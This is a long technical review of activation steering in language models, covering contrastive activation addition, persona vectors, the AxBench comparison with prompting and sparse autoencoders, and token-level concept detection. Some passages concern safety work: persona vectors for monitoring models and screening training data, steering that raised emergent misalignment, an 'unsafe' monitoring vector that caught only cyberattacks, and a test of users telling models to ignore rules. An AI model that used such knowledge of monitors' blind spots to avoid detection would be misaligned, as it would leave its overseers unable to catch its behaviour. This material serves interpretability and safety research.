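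This also means that part of the link between agreement and effect size comes from averaging. The individual differences had similar lengths in all datasets, so their mean is shorter when they agree less. Braun and colleagues mostly added this mean vector at strength 1, and a shorter vector has a weaker effect. The share of anti-steerable examples is more convincing evidence, because even a small shift in the right direction counts as a success.

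The second predictor is separation. Project all activations onto the line through the two means, and divide the distance between the means by the spread of the groups:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the means of the projected positive and negative activations, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If the projections are normally distributed, d′ = 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 and d′ = 3 to an AUROC of 0.98. The two groups hardly overlapped in datasets that steered well and overlapped heavily in the worst ones. Separation and agreement were correlated, so they probably reflect the same underlying property.

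The longer study also projected the activations onto the directions of trained linear classifiers, and these separated the groups with little or no overlap even in the worst datasets. But the study projected the same 1,000 activations that each classifier was trained on, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can almost always separate so few points, even with random labels. The separation therefore doesn't show that the model represents these traits clearly along a different direction.

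### The limits of a constant shift

Contrastive activation addition moves every activation by the same vector. The longer study argues that this can work reliably only if the differences for a trait point in similar directions and have similar lengths, so that one strength suits most examples. The problem was variation in direction. The relative spread of the lengths was about the same in datasets where steering worked well and in those where it worked badly. The study concludes that a constant shift is too simple an approximation for many traits.

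That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence, because the study did not try a more flexible method on the same datasets. Low agreement could also arise without any complicated representation. One source is the answer letter. If the trait contributes c to each difference and the letter contributes e or −e, at right angles to c, then

dᵢ = c ± e and v = c

as long as the letters are balanced. The vector is perfect, but agreement is only |c| / √(|c|² + |e|²). If the letter's part is twice as long as the trait's, agreement is 0.45.

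The seven kinds of prompt provide some evidence on this. When the prompt contained an instruction and no appended letter, ten pairs were enough in most datasets to produce a vector whose similarity to the one from all the data was above 0.95. With only a letter appended, most datasets needed about 150 pairs to reach that similarity. So the differences agreed much better without the letters, but the resulting vectors steered no better.

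Agreement is therefore useful for comparing traits within one prompt format, but raising it by changing the format does not make steering more reliable. This is probably because the pairs share an instruction whose wording adds the same component to every difference. Any confound present in all the pairs would raise agreement in the same way, so agreement cannot show whether the shared direction is the trait.

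A dataset may also mix several traits under one name. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that sycophancy datasets fall into two clusters in small Llama 3 models. Probes transferred very well within a cluster but poorly between clusters. A single mean over both clusters would fall between their two directions, and two separate vectors might work better than a nonlinear method.

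### Persona vectors

Multiple-choice questions are a rather artificial source of behaviour. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which come from a model's free-form answers and need only a description of the trait. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give a language model the description. It writes pairs of system prompts that encourage or discourage the trait, questions that may bring the trait out, and a scoring rubric.
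2. Have the target model answer the questions under both kinds of system prompt.
3. Have a judge model score how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 0 to 100, and check that the two groups differ.
4. Average the activations over all tokens of the answers in each group, and subtract.

The automation makes it easy to cover many traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to 240 traits, using five pairs of system prompts and 2,400 answers on each side for every trait. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that small open models can write the prompts almost as well as a leading commercial model.

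The last step is still a difference in means, so if the prompts that ask for evil answers also make the model theatrical or long-winded, the vector will include those traits too.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes uses beyond steering a finished model. Researchers can monitor a model by scoring its activations against the vector, or subtract the vector to suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident. A more ambitious use is to screen training data before fine-tuning and remove examples that would push the model towards an unwanted trait.

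#### Predicting the effects of training data

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger shifts along the "evil" vector were associated with more evil answers after fine-tuning. Training data in which an evil character speaks produced larger shifts than data with merely incorrect advice. However, the shift is the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, so it can only be measured after fine-tuning. The result is therefore better evidence for monitoring than for prediction.

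*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested screening more directly by comparing two training sets, "instructed" and "immersive", that implant the same seven false facts in different ways. It ran both sets through the original Qwen3.6-27B and scored them with eight persona vectors, all of which had perfectly separated new examples of their traits. The instructed set scored significantly higher on sycophancy for all seven facts, on dishonesty for four and on manipulativeness for three. The immersive set scored higher on evil and on callousness, for three facts each.

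Which set looks more dangerous therefore depends on the vector, which a developer would have to choose before knowing the outcome. *Knowingly Wrong* adds that sycophancy, the only consistent signal, is also the hardest to interpret as a sign of misalignment. A perfect AUROC on system-prompted answers evidently does not guarantee a clear result on ordinary training data.

#### Steering during training

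Developers can also use the vector during fine-tuning, but steering away from an unwanted trait can backfire. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment on models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow data. Subtracting the persona direction during training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, whereas a random vector of the same length lowered it.

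Training probably compensated for the subtraction by changing the weights to produce more of the trait, and those changes remained once the subtraction stopped. By the same logic, adding the vector during training can protect a model, because training then changes the weights less towards producing the trait. In the same experiment, removing the activation's component along the direction, instead of subtracting a fixed amount, lowered misalignment. So the choice of operation can reverse the result even with the same vector.

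### How reliable persona vectors are

*The Assistant Axis* covers many traits, but extracting a vector for a trait does not show that the vector can steer the model. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested steering for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. These included the manner of a therapist, a teacher and an AI agent, and general traits such as sarcasm. The researchers had a judge model score the answers from 0 to 100, then sorted the traits by their score without steering and their average gain at the highest steering strength.

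| Category | Score without steering | Gain from steering | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less | 24 traits | 29 traits |
| Steerable | Below 70 | 10 or more | 28 traits | 18 traits |
| Intractable | Below 70 | 10 or less | 1 trait | 5 traits |

The recipe produced no vector for the remaining trait in gpt-oss-20b, "evil", because the model refused to write evil answers. The largest gains came from exaggerated or undesirable styles such as hyperbole, while all nine traits of a good AI agent, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models.

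Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering works mainly for traits that depart from a model's default behaviour, but the scoring scale may explain much of this result. A trait that already scores 95 out of 100 can gain at most 5 points, so it cannot count as steerable however good its vector is. They also found that a simple rule based on the unsteered score and any refusal to produce examples gave the right category for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. Subtracting the vectors of natural traits would be a fairer test, but the study only added vectors, at strengths from 0 to 2.5.

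They then added two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. Both traits appeared in 64 pairs, and one dominated in 67. In the other 40, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when steering towards that trait alone. All 40 failures involved two steerable traits. Both vectors were added at full strength, so the total push was usually larger than with one vector, and some of the failures may be due to this excess rather than to a conflict between the traits.

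Zeng and colleagues did not compare their vectors with random ones, but *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) made that comparison for sycophancy. Without steering, Gemma 2 27B gave the sycophantic answer 59.7% of the time. Subtracting a sycophancy vector made by contrastive activation addition lowered this rate by 8.9 percentage points. At the same strength, ten random vectors changed the rate by an average of +3.0 points when added and −0.5 points when subtracted. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction, not just on disturbing the model.

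But vectors for quite different personas also reduced sycophancy. Adding a sceptic vector lowered the rate by 9.6 points, a judge vector by 9.3 and a devil's advocate vector by 8.7. In Qwen 3 32B, the sceptic vector lowered it by 18.1 points and the sycophancy vector by 20.9. A drop in sycophancy is therefore poor evidence that a vector represents sycophancy in particular, since a general readiness to disagree also lowers the rate.

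Persona vectors can steer as unevenly as the earlier multiple-choice vectors. Zeng and colleagues eventually obtained an "evil" vector for gpt-oss-20b from a version that someone had fine-tuned to be amoral. Adding it to the original model produced an average evil score of 61.6 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 44.4. If every answer had scored either 0 or 100, the standard deviation for that average would have been 48.6, so most answers must have been close to one of the extremes. Some of the remaining refusals came after the model wrote in its reasoning that it was heading towards harmful content.

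## The AxBench comparison with prompting and sparse autoencoders

Most of the studies in the last section compared steered models only with unsteered ones. But a user can also get a model to write about a concept, such as apple trees, simply by asking. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared concept vectors with prompting, finetuning and sparse autoencoders on hundreds of concepts, and found that prompting steered models best.

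### How the benchmark works

AxBench takes its concepts from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. A language model had written a short description of each dictionary direction, such as "terms related to apple trees". The benchmark uses 500 of these descriptions for each of four layers, two in the 2-billion-parameter model and two in the 9-billion-parameter model. For each concept, the training data contain 72 responses with the concept and 72 without it. The two groups respond to different instructions, so the topics of the instructions don't cancel within pairs, unlike in contrastive activation addition.

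In the detection task, a method has to give texts with the concept higher scores than texts without it. In the steering task, it has to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary requests, for example by mentioning apple trees while explaining how to sort a list. GPT-4o mini then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contains the concept (c), whether it follows the instruction (i) and whether it is fluent (f). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

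3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

and it is 0 if any rating is 0. An answer with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. A flawless answer that never mentions apple trees scores 0, and so does one that only repeats "apple". Too little steering therefore looks as bad as too much, and the right strength differs between concepts. The researchers try several strengths on five instructions and score the best one on five others.

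The prompting baseline is strong. GPT-4o mini writes a separate prompt for each concept. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that these prompts average 93 tokens. Its repeat of the test on the larger model produced a score of 1.079, almost the same as the original result.

### Good detectors that steer badly

The table gives the original steering scores, out of 2. LoRA finetunes a model by adding small trainable matrices to its weights, and LoReFT trains small edits to its activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, learns a single direction for both detection and steering.

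| Method | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

LoReFT came close to prompting on the smaller model, but the difference in means got less than a third of prompting's score at all three of these layers. In detection, methods that read the activations did best, and the difference in means was the best of them. Sparse autoencoders trailed in both tasks. On another benchmark, MIB, they also did worse than directions trained on labels. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) describes MIB as a test of how well methods recover the components that cause a model's behaviour.

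A method can also steer very well while barely detecting the concept. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained small adapters on the AxBench concepts and then used them as detectors. Raising the learning rate from 0.003 to 0.03 improved the steering score from 0.851 to 0.867 but lowered the AUROC from 0.607 to 0.571, where 0.5 is chance.

The autoencoders' poor result is surprising because the benchmark favours them in one respect. Each concept is the description of a dictionary direction, so the dictionary always has a direction labelled with it, which might not be true in practice. Either the descriptions are wrong or many of the directions have little effect on the output.

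### Choosing better dictionary directions

Researchers usually describe a direction by the texts on which it is active, but that description may not predict what amplifying it does. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give the example of a direction in layer 8 that is active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately did little, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A direction in layer 22 was not active on words about hair, but amplifying it produced sentences about hair.

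To find directions of the second kind, Arad and colleagues list the 20 tokens that a direction most resembles in the model's output vocabulary. They amplify the direction after the neutral words "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked of these tokens:

output score = P(with steering) − P(without steering), where P = (1 − r/V) · p

Here r is the token's rank among all possible next tokens, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. Directions in the first half of the model mostly scored near zero, while high scores appeared in roughly the last third. But steering can still fail in late layers. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), it failed at every strength tried for 2.7% of the tested directions at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model, and for 46% at layer 36.

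When Arad and colleagues kept only directions with an output score of at least 0.1, the 9-billion-parameter model's steering score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over the original autoencoder results, but selection accounts for only part of it, because their rerun without selection scored 0.293 and 0.387. They also used different instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the original evaluation, and they averaged each rating over a concept's answers before taking the harmonic mean.

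That last change can only raise the score. Suppose one answer is fluent but lacks the concept (c = 0, i = 2, f = 2), and another has the concept but is gibberish (c = 2, i = 2, f = 0). If each answer is scored separately, both get 0. Averaging the ratings across the two answers first gives 1, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.2. The scores for prompting and the other methods came from the original paper, so the comparison with them is unfair.

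Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead blame the labels. They discarded the written descriptions and relabelled directions in the 9-billion-parameter model using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each direction and tag, they computed a version of F1 that treats every tag as equally rare:

F1 = 2t / (2t + 999u + 1 − t)

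where t is the share of tagged posts on which the direction counts as active and u is the share of other posts. The factor 999 corresponds to a tag on one post in a thousand. A direction that is active on half of the baseball posts and 0.1% of the others gets 0.40, while one that is active on all baseball posts and 1% of the others gets only 0.17. The rule thus prefers directions that miss many cases to those that raise false alarms. After removing tags with fewer than 50 posts and directions with low output scores, Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches.

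With these labels, steering reached about the level of the original LoRA result in several forums, though it remained below prompting. Prompting also improved, so simpler labels probably helped. But the gap between steering and prompting nearly closed on the concept rating, the only rating that depends on the label. Dropping the output score from the selection made little difference. Many of the directions in AxBench therefore probably did affect the output but had wrong or unhelpful descriptions.

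Both replies measure how well the best directions work, but selection may discard the direction for the particular concept a user wants and leave no replacement. The Stack Exchange labels are also mostly popular topics, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well for a concept like sycophancy.

Steering can also use many of the dictionary's features at once instead of a single direction. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) does this to make answers fit a chosen level of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning tasks. Under AxBench's scoring rules, its method beat the same kind of optimisation on ordinary activations at five of six levels, though often by a small margin. For "Understand", its method scored 0.950, optimisation on ordinary activations scored 0.907, and contrastive activation addition scored 0.752.

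### Training the vector to steer

The difference in means comes from a formula that never checks whether adding the vector produces the desired text. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors for that purpose. Their simpler version adjusts the vector until adding it makes the example answers with the concept as probable as possible. The other version, RePS, uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. When the vector v is added, the answer with the concept should become the more probable one. The plain answer should become more probable when the activation is replaced by

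h′ = h − max(0, h · v) v / |v|²

which removes whatever lies along v in the positive direction.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – | – |
| Trained vector, simpler version | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
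| Trained vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |

The methods in the second and third rows both add one fixed vector at every token, but training the vector more than doubles the score. A constant shift can therefore do much better than the original AxBench results suggested. The main problem is that the difference in means finds the wrong direction for this task. The two largest models come from the newer Gemma 3 family, and Wu, Yu and colleagues tested them on fewer concepts and with longer answers, so the columns are not fully comparable. Even so, prompting's lead over the RePS vector does not seem to shrink with model size.

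Part of the remaining gap may come from using the same vector for every instruction. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to generate steering vectors from a description of the concept. On the 9-billion-parameter model, for concepts from the training data, this method scored 0.751 when the network received only the description. When the network also received the model's activations on the user's instruction, the method scored 1.091, against 1.075 for prompting. For new concepts it scored 0.934, against 1.091 for prompting.

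Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked at what prompting itself does to the activations. They ran the same answer through a model with and without the steering prompt and subtracted the activations. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. They then trained a vector whose strength depends on the activation at each token,

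h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

with w, b and v all learned from prompted answers. Heyman and Vandeputte report that this compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. The direction v is still the same everywhere, but the method now includes a small detector, w, that decides where to apply it.

Users can also argue against a prompt, a weakness that ordinary steering scores don't measure. Wu, Yu and colleagues gave models 20 rules about what not to write and had users tell the model to ignore them. They scored answers as in AxBench, except that an answer got a high concept rating for leaving the concept out. In the 27-billion-parameter model, a prompt before the user's message scored 0.275, a prompt after it scored 0.135, and subtracting the RePS vector scored 0.734. Without such attacks, prompting was better at suppressing concepts too.

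### The judge, the threshold and the current ranking

Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that clearly matched the requested topic but got a concept rating of 0. Danish students who rated some of the answers tended to score them higher than the judge, GPT-4o mini, did. The small trial found no clear sign that the judge favours one steering method over another. Such a bias would be more serious than harshness, which would lower all the scores without necessarily changing the methods' order.

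A developer who needs nearly flawless text might, however, prefer a different method from the one at the top of the ranking. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested several steering methods on 50 AxBench concepts and required minimum ratings for fluency and instruction following. A minimum of 1.0 barely lowered the scores. Above 1.2, scores dropped sharply, most of all for the methods with the strongest steering effects. At 1.7, no concept met the minimum with every method.

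By late 2026, trained methods had beaten the original prompting scores on the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* reports 0.914 for LoRA and 0.867 for a lighter adapter, where prompting had scored about 0.7. On larger models, prompting still beats a fixed vector, though not always a vector that adapts to the instruction or the token. Dictionary directions steer better than the first AxBench results suggested, but there is still no good evidence that they beat prompting. The plain difference in means still detects concepts well but steers weakly. Nearly all of these results come from Gemma models, and the concepts are mostly topics that a judge can recognise in a short text.

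### Denoising with a sparse autoencoder

If the difference in means points in the wrong direction, it might be possible to correct it without training a new vector. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, assume that activations mix the concept with accidental features of the examples, and that a sparse autoencoder can separate the two. Their method works as follows:

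1. Run the autoencoder on every example, which turns each activation into a list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, and so on.
2. Give each feature the score s = |f̄₊ − f̄₋| / (σ₊² + σ₋²), where f̄₊ and f̄₋ are its average strengths in the positive and negative examples and σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances.
3. Multiply the k features with the highest scores by a factor m between 10 and 100, and leave the others unchanged.
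4. Rebuild the activation from the new list, and add back the part of the original that the autoencoder had failed to reproduce.
5. Compute the difference in means or train a linear probe on the rebuilt activations.

Despite the name, this removes nothing. Multiplying a feature by m is the same as adding m − 1 further copies of it, and everything else returns unchanged in the fourth step. The new difference in means is therefore

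v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ (f̄₊ − f̄₋) d

where the sum runs over the selected features and d is each feature's direction in the dictionary. With m = 20, the selected features count 20 times as much as before, while the supposed noise keeps its original size. The new vector is usually much longer as well. Unless Zhao, Wu and colleagues rescaled it, part of any improvement could come from stronger steering.

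The selection rule also depends on the scale of a feature, because it divides by the variance rather than the standard deviation. Suppose one feature averages 10 in the positive examples and 0 in the negative ones, with a standard deviation of 5 in both groups. Its score is 10/50 = 0.2. A feature with the same pattern at a hundredth of the size separates the examples equally well but scores 20. The rule thus favours weak features, which add little to the vector even after multiplication.

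Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested the method on six traits at layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, using an autoencoder with 131,072 features. The table shows how much steering raised the share of answers with the desired trait, in percentage points.

| Desired trait | Linear probe | Denoised probe | Difference in means | Denoised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 10 | 22 | 18 | 24 |
| Corrigibility | 6 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
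| Preferring a reward now | 14 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Positive product reviews | 18 | 22 | 38 | 44 |
| Left-leaning political speech | 12 | 22 | 20 | 36 |
| Positive tweets | −2 | 8 | −2 | 2 |

Denoising helped in all 12 comparisons, by 2 to 16 points. But each test had only 50 questions, so a single answer was worth 2 points. The denoised methods also had two extra settings, k with seven possible values and m with five. The researchers list no separate set for tuning, so they probably picked the best combination on the test questions, which would produce some improvement by luck. In Gemma 2 2B, seven of the 12 scores rose, four stayed the same and one fell, and only one gain was larger than 4 points.

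A control experiment gives better evidence that the selected features matter. When Zhao, Wu and colleagues amplified the features that the rule had rejected, steering usually got worse, but it sometimes worked about as well as before. They suggest that the autoencoder may spread a concept over many features, some of which the rule misses. Consistent with this, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to find those that steer well, and that features similar to a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well.

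It is unclear how much noise there was to remove, since random variation largely averages out in a difference in means. The remaining differences are mostly systematic, and the selection rule does not distinguish concepts from confounds. In the sentences where plural subjects nearly always had a relative clause, a feature for relative clauses would separate the two groups very well, so the method would multiply that feature by 20.

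The autoencoder can also add errors. Suppose a concept lies along (1,1), but the dictionary has a feature only for the first coordinate. The difference in means finds the right direction. With m = 20, the denoised vector points along (20,1), and its cosine similarity with the concept falls from 1 to 0.74. Adding back the reconstruction error keeps the second coordinate in the vector, but at a twentieth of its proper weight relative to the first. Denoising therefore relies on the dictionary representing the concept well, and AxBench gives some reason to doubt that it usually does.

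### Splitting a vector into parts

Training an autoencoder directly on activation differences avoids the need for a general-purpose dictionary. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) match each token's activation in the positive texts with the most similar activation in the negative texts and subtract the two. They then train an autoencoder with only 16 directions to rebuild each difference from about four of them. To name a direction, they steer the model along it and have GPT-5.4 compare the answers with unsteered ones. Language model judges then discard directions that are irrelevant, duplicated or poorly described by their names.

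Matching positive activations to negative ones cancels much of what depends only on the token. It also changes the contrast class, because one negative activation can be matched to many positive ones. As a result, the matched differences no longer average exactly to the difference in means, which is the vector they are meant to explain.

Hiramatsu and colleagues built a medical vector by contrasting answers to biomedical questions with general ones, and an "unsafe" vector by contrasting harmful answers with safe ones. They built both vectors at two layers each of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 20 of Qwen, the medical vector split into cell signalling, treatments, research findings, and diseases with their complications. To measure consistency, they steered answers to 128 instructions, had a language model name the most prominent new concept in each answer, and computed the average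 cosine similarity between embeddings of these names. The parts were more consistent than the whole vector in seven of eight settings, with average similarities of 0.29 to 0.55 for the parts and 0.14 to 0.24 for the whole vector.

The exception was the unsafe vector at layer 13 of Qwen, which scored 0.504, while its parts averaged 0.438. This vector had narrowed to "cyberattacks", although the harmful answers also covered explosives, trafficking and misinformation. It was the best of the eight by the consistency measure, but probably among the worst at representing unsafe content in general. Someone who used it to monitor a model might miss most other kinds of harm. The unsafe vectors also contained parts that made the models call a request illegal, which the name "unsafe" doesn't suggest.

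High consistency, then, means that a vector is narrow. That is useful if the extra breadth comes from a confound, but medicine includes both cell signalling and surgery, so a good medical vector should bring up different topics in answers to different questions. Splitting is most useful for inspecting a vector, since a person can look at the parts and decide which belong to the concept, while the autoencoder cannot.

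Some of the improvement also comes from discarding bad candidates. Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the same filter to randomly chosen differences between matched activations, and those that passed were also more consistent than the whole vector, though in most settings less consistent than the autoencoder's directions. Singular value decomposition is a simpler alternative that finds the perpendicular directions accounting for most of the differences. It also recovered cell signalling and disease, but the parts it found in Llama's medical vector included climate change and neural networks too. Other ways of cleaning vectors also need no autoencoder, such as removing from emotion vectors the components prominent in neutral text.

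## Cars, animals and joy, and the few tokens that carry the signal

Researchers can denoise a concept vector or split it into parts, but they can also leave it unchanged and rely on fewer tokens. A detector scores each token or image patch separately, and many of these scores are misleading even when the vector is good.

In *SuperActivators*, Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025) start with a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror. They score each patch against vectors for "animal", "person" and "car". One region scores high for both "animal" and "person", although the picture contains no person. This may be the kind of entanglement that Nicolson and colleagues found between "red" and "triangle". Many patches that show the car score low for "car".

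"Joy" has the same problem in text. In a comment about a random act of kindness, the passage labelled as joyful is "I love reading positive stories!! Happy for you, OP!" A few of its tokens scored extremely high for joy, but many scored no higher than the neutral text around them, so no threshold separates the passage from the rest. Part of this noise arises because the labels mark whole passages. "For" and "you" therefore count as joyful tokens, though it is not obvious that a perfect vector should score them highly.

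### Two overlapping distributions

For each concept, Goldberg and colleagues compare the scores of all tokens labelled with the concept (in-concept) with the scores of tokens from texts or pictures that do not contain it (out-of-concept). They leave out the unlabelled tokens in texts and pictures that do contain it, because attention may have moved information about the concept into them. That makes sense for deciding whether a picture contains a car. But finding where the car is requires separating its tokens from the unlabelled tokens in the same picture, which is probably harder.

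They compared the scores of in-concept and out-of-concept tokens in the 11-billion-parameter vision version of Llama 3.2, using pictures labelled with materials such as wood and glass. At every layer, the out-of-concept scores were roughly normal and centred on zero. In early layers, the in-concept scores looked much the same. In later layers, some in-concept scores were much higher, but most still overlapped with the out-of-concept scores. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of in-concept tokens scored above the 98th percentile of the out-of-concept scores.

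Goldberg and colleagues call the tokens in the high tail SuperActivators. They argue that these tokens reliably indicate the concept because they stand out from the background and occur in most of the samples that contain it. For the second point, they report that most pictures containing the concept have at least one token above the 98th percentile. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 2% of out-of-concept tokens are also above that line by definition. A picture with 256 patches would have about five such tokens even if it didn't contain the concept. If the scores were independent, 99% of concept-free pictures would have at least one. Neighbouring patches resemble each other, so the real share is lower, but a useful detector needs a much higher threshold.

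### Why a few tokens might pull ahead

The proposed explanation is about attention. For each token, an attention head computes how well that token matches every token in the input, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and adds a weighted sum of information from those tokens to the residual stream. Suppose that a head uses only the concept direction for both steps. The match between tokens i and j is then γsᵢsⱼ, where s is a token's concept score, and token j contributes λsⱼ along the concept direction. The new score of token i is

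sᵢ′ = sᵢ + λ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = exp(γsᵢsⱼ) / Σₖ exp(γsᵢsₖ)

Here γ is how strongly the concept guides attention, and λ is how strongly the head writes the concept back. The sum is a weighted average of all the scores. A token with a high score gives more weight to other high-scoring tokens, so its average is higher and it gains more than a low-scoring token does. From this, Goldberg and colleagues prove that the gap between any two tokens a and b grows:

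sₐ′ − s_b′ = (1 + λγV)(sₐ − s_b)

V is the variance of the scores under the attention weights, averaged over the interval between s_b and sₐ. It is positive unless all tokens have the same score.

A second theorem covers which gaps grow fastest. Let T(s) be the new score of a token whose old score was s. Its second derivative is

T″(s) = λγ² · E[(sⱼ − m)³]

where the expectation uses the attention weights and m is the weighted mean. The third moment is positive when the weighted scores have a long tail on the right. In that case T gets steeper as s rises, so gaps near the top grow faster than gaps further down, and a few tokens pull away from the rest.

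For example, take γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, with ten tokens at score 0, one at 1 and one at 2. A token at 0 matches every token equally, so all its weights are 1/12 and it gains (1 + 2)/12 = 0.25. The token at 1 gains 0.49 and the token at 2 gains 0.87. The table shows what happens if the same head acts four times.

| Step | Ten background tokens | Middle token | Top token | Lower gap | Upper gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
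| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.49 | 2.87 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 2.85 | 5.16 | 1.94 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 7.83 | 10.31 | 4.26 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 13.84 | 18.14 | 20.61 | 4.29 | 2.48 |

In the first step the upper gap grows by 38% and the lower one by 24%, as the second theorem predicts. In the third step the upper gap grows by only 7%, while the lower one more than doubles. By then the two upper tokens give nearly all their attention to the top token, so there is little variance left to widen the gap between them. In the fourth step all tokens gain almost the same amount and the gaps barely change, although the top score doubles.

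The ten background tokens, which started at zero, have now reached two thirds of the top score. Goldberg and colleagues call this equalisation, and they prove that the ratios between scores on the same side of zero eventually approach 1, with the remaining difference shrinking by a factor of about 1 + λ per layer. So the theory predicts a distinct tail for only a limited number of layers, after which equalisation would erase it. Goldberg and colleagues place real transformers in the earlier phase because the observed distributions fit there. The tail therefore supports the theory less strongly than a prediction made in advance would, since stronger heads or more layers could have explained a missing tail.

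### Looking for such heads in real models

Real heads also respond to grammar, position and other concepts. To allow for this, Goldberg and colleagues suppose that other influences change each match by at most ξ and each new score by at most ε. The gap formula then has an extra term of either sign, whose size is at most

½λ(e^(4ξ) − 1)R + 2ε

where R is the distance between the highest and lowest scores. In the example R is 2, so with ξ = 0.1 and ε = 0 the extra term could be as large as 0.49. That is more than the 0.38 by which the upper gap grew in the first step, although the matches themselves range from 0 to 2. This is a worst case, and the gap might well grow anyway. But the theorem no longer guarantees it, even with fairly little interference.

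To test whether real heads behave this way, Goldberg and colleagues measured γ and λ for individual heads and compared them with the values for 5,000 random directions. In every model they tested, each concept had at least one head for which both values were unusually high, with a median of six such heads per concept. Most were in the early and middle layers, where the two distributions also separate fastest.

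They then removed heads one at a time, starting with those most closely aligned with the concept, and compared the results with removing heads in 64 random orders. They measured the difference in average score between the top 5% of tokens and the tokens between the 40th and 60th percentiles. Removing the aligned heads first shrank this difference more than a random order did for 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model. The exceptions were "appliance", "electronic" and "TV" in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions.

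This is good evidence that the aligned heads help separate high-scoring tokens from typical ones, but it is less clear that they do so in the way the theory describes. If each token attended only to itself, a head would multiply every score by 1 + λ. That would also widen the gap between the top and middle scores, without changing the shape of the distribution. A sharper test would be to check whether removing the heads shrinks the upper gaps by a larger proportion than the lower ones.

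The theory also uses a single concept direction throughout the model, whereas Henry found that these directions rotate considerably between layers. Goldberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their experiments by fitting one direction before the attention step and another after it. They also reproduced the predicted growth and equalisation over 100 steps in a simulation with artificial heads. The simulation confirms the algebra, but it applies the same head 100 times, which real models do not do.

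The theory also does not explain where the initial asymmetry comes from, as they acknowledge. In the example, two tokens start above the rest. If the scores were symmetric around zero, the lowest tokens would pull away as fast as the highest. A plausible source in text is the vocabulary, since the embedding of "happy" probably contains some of the joy vector before any attention takes place, while that of "for" does not.

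### Turning token scores into one verdict

A detector has to combine many token scores into one to decide whether a whole text or picture contains a concept. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes many kinds of probe as a computation at each token followed by a rule for combining the results. The table lists the rules compared in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025).

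| Rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all token scores |
| Last token | Score of the final token |
| Maximum | Highest token score |
| Maximum of rolling means | Highest average over any stretch of a fixed number of tokens |
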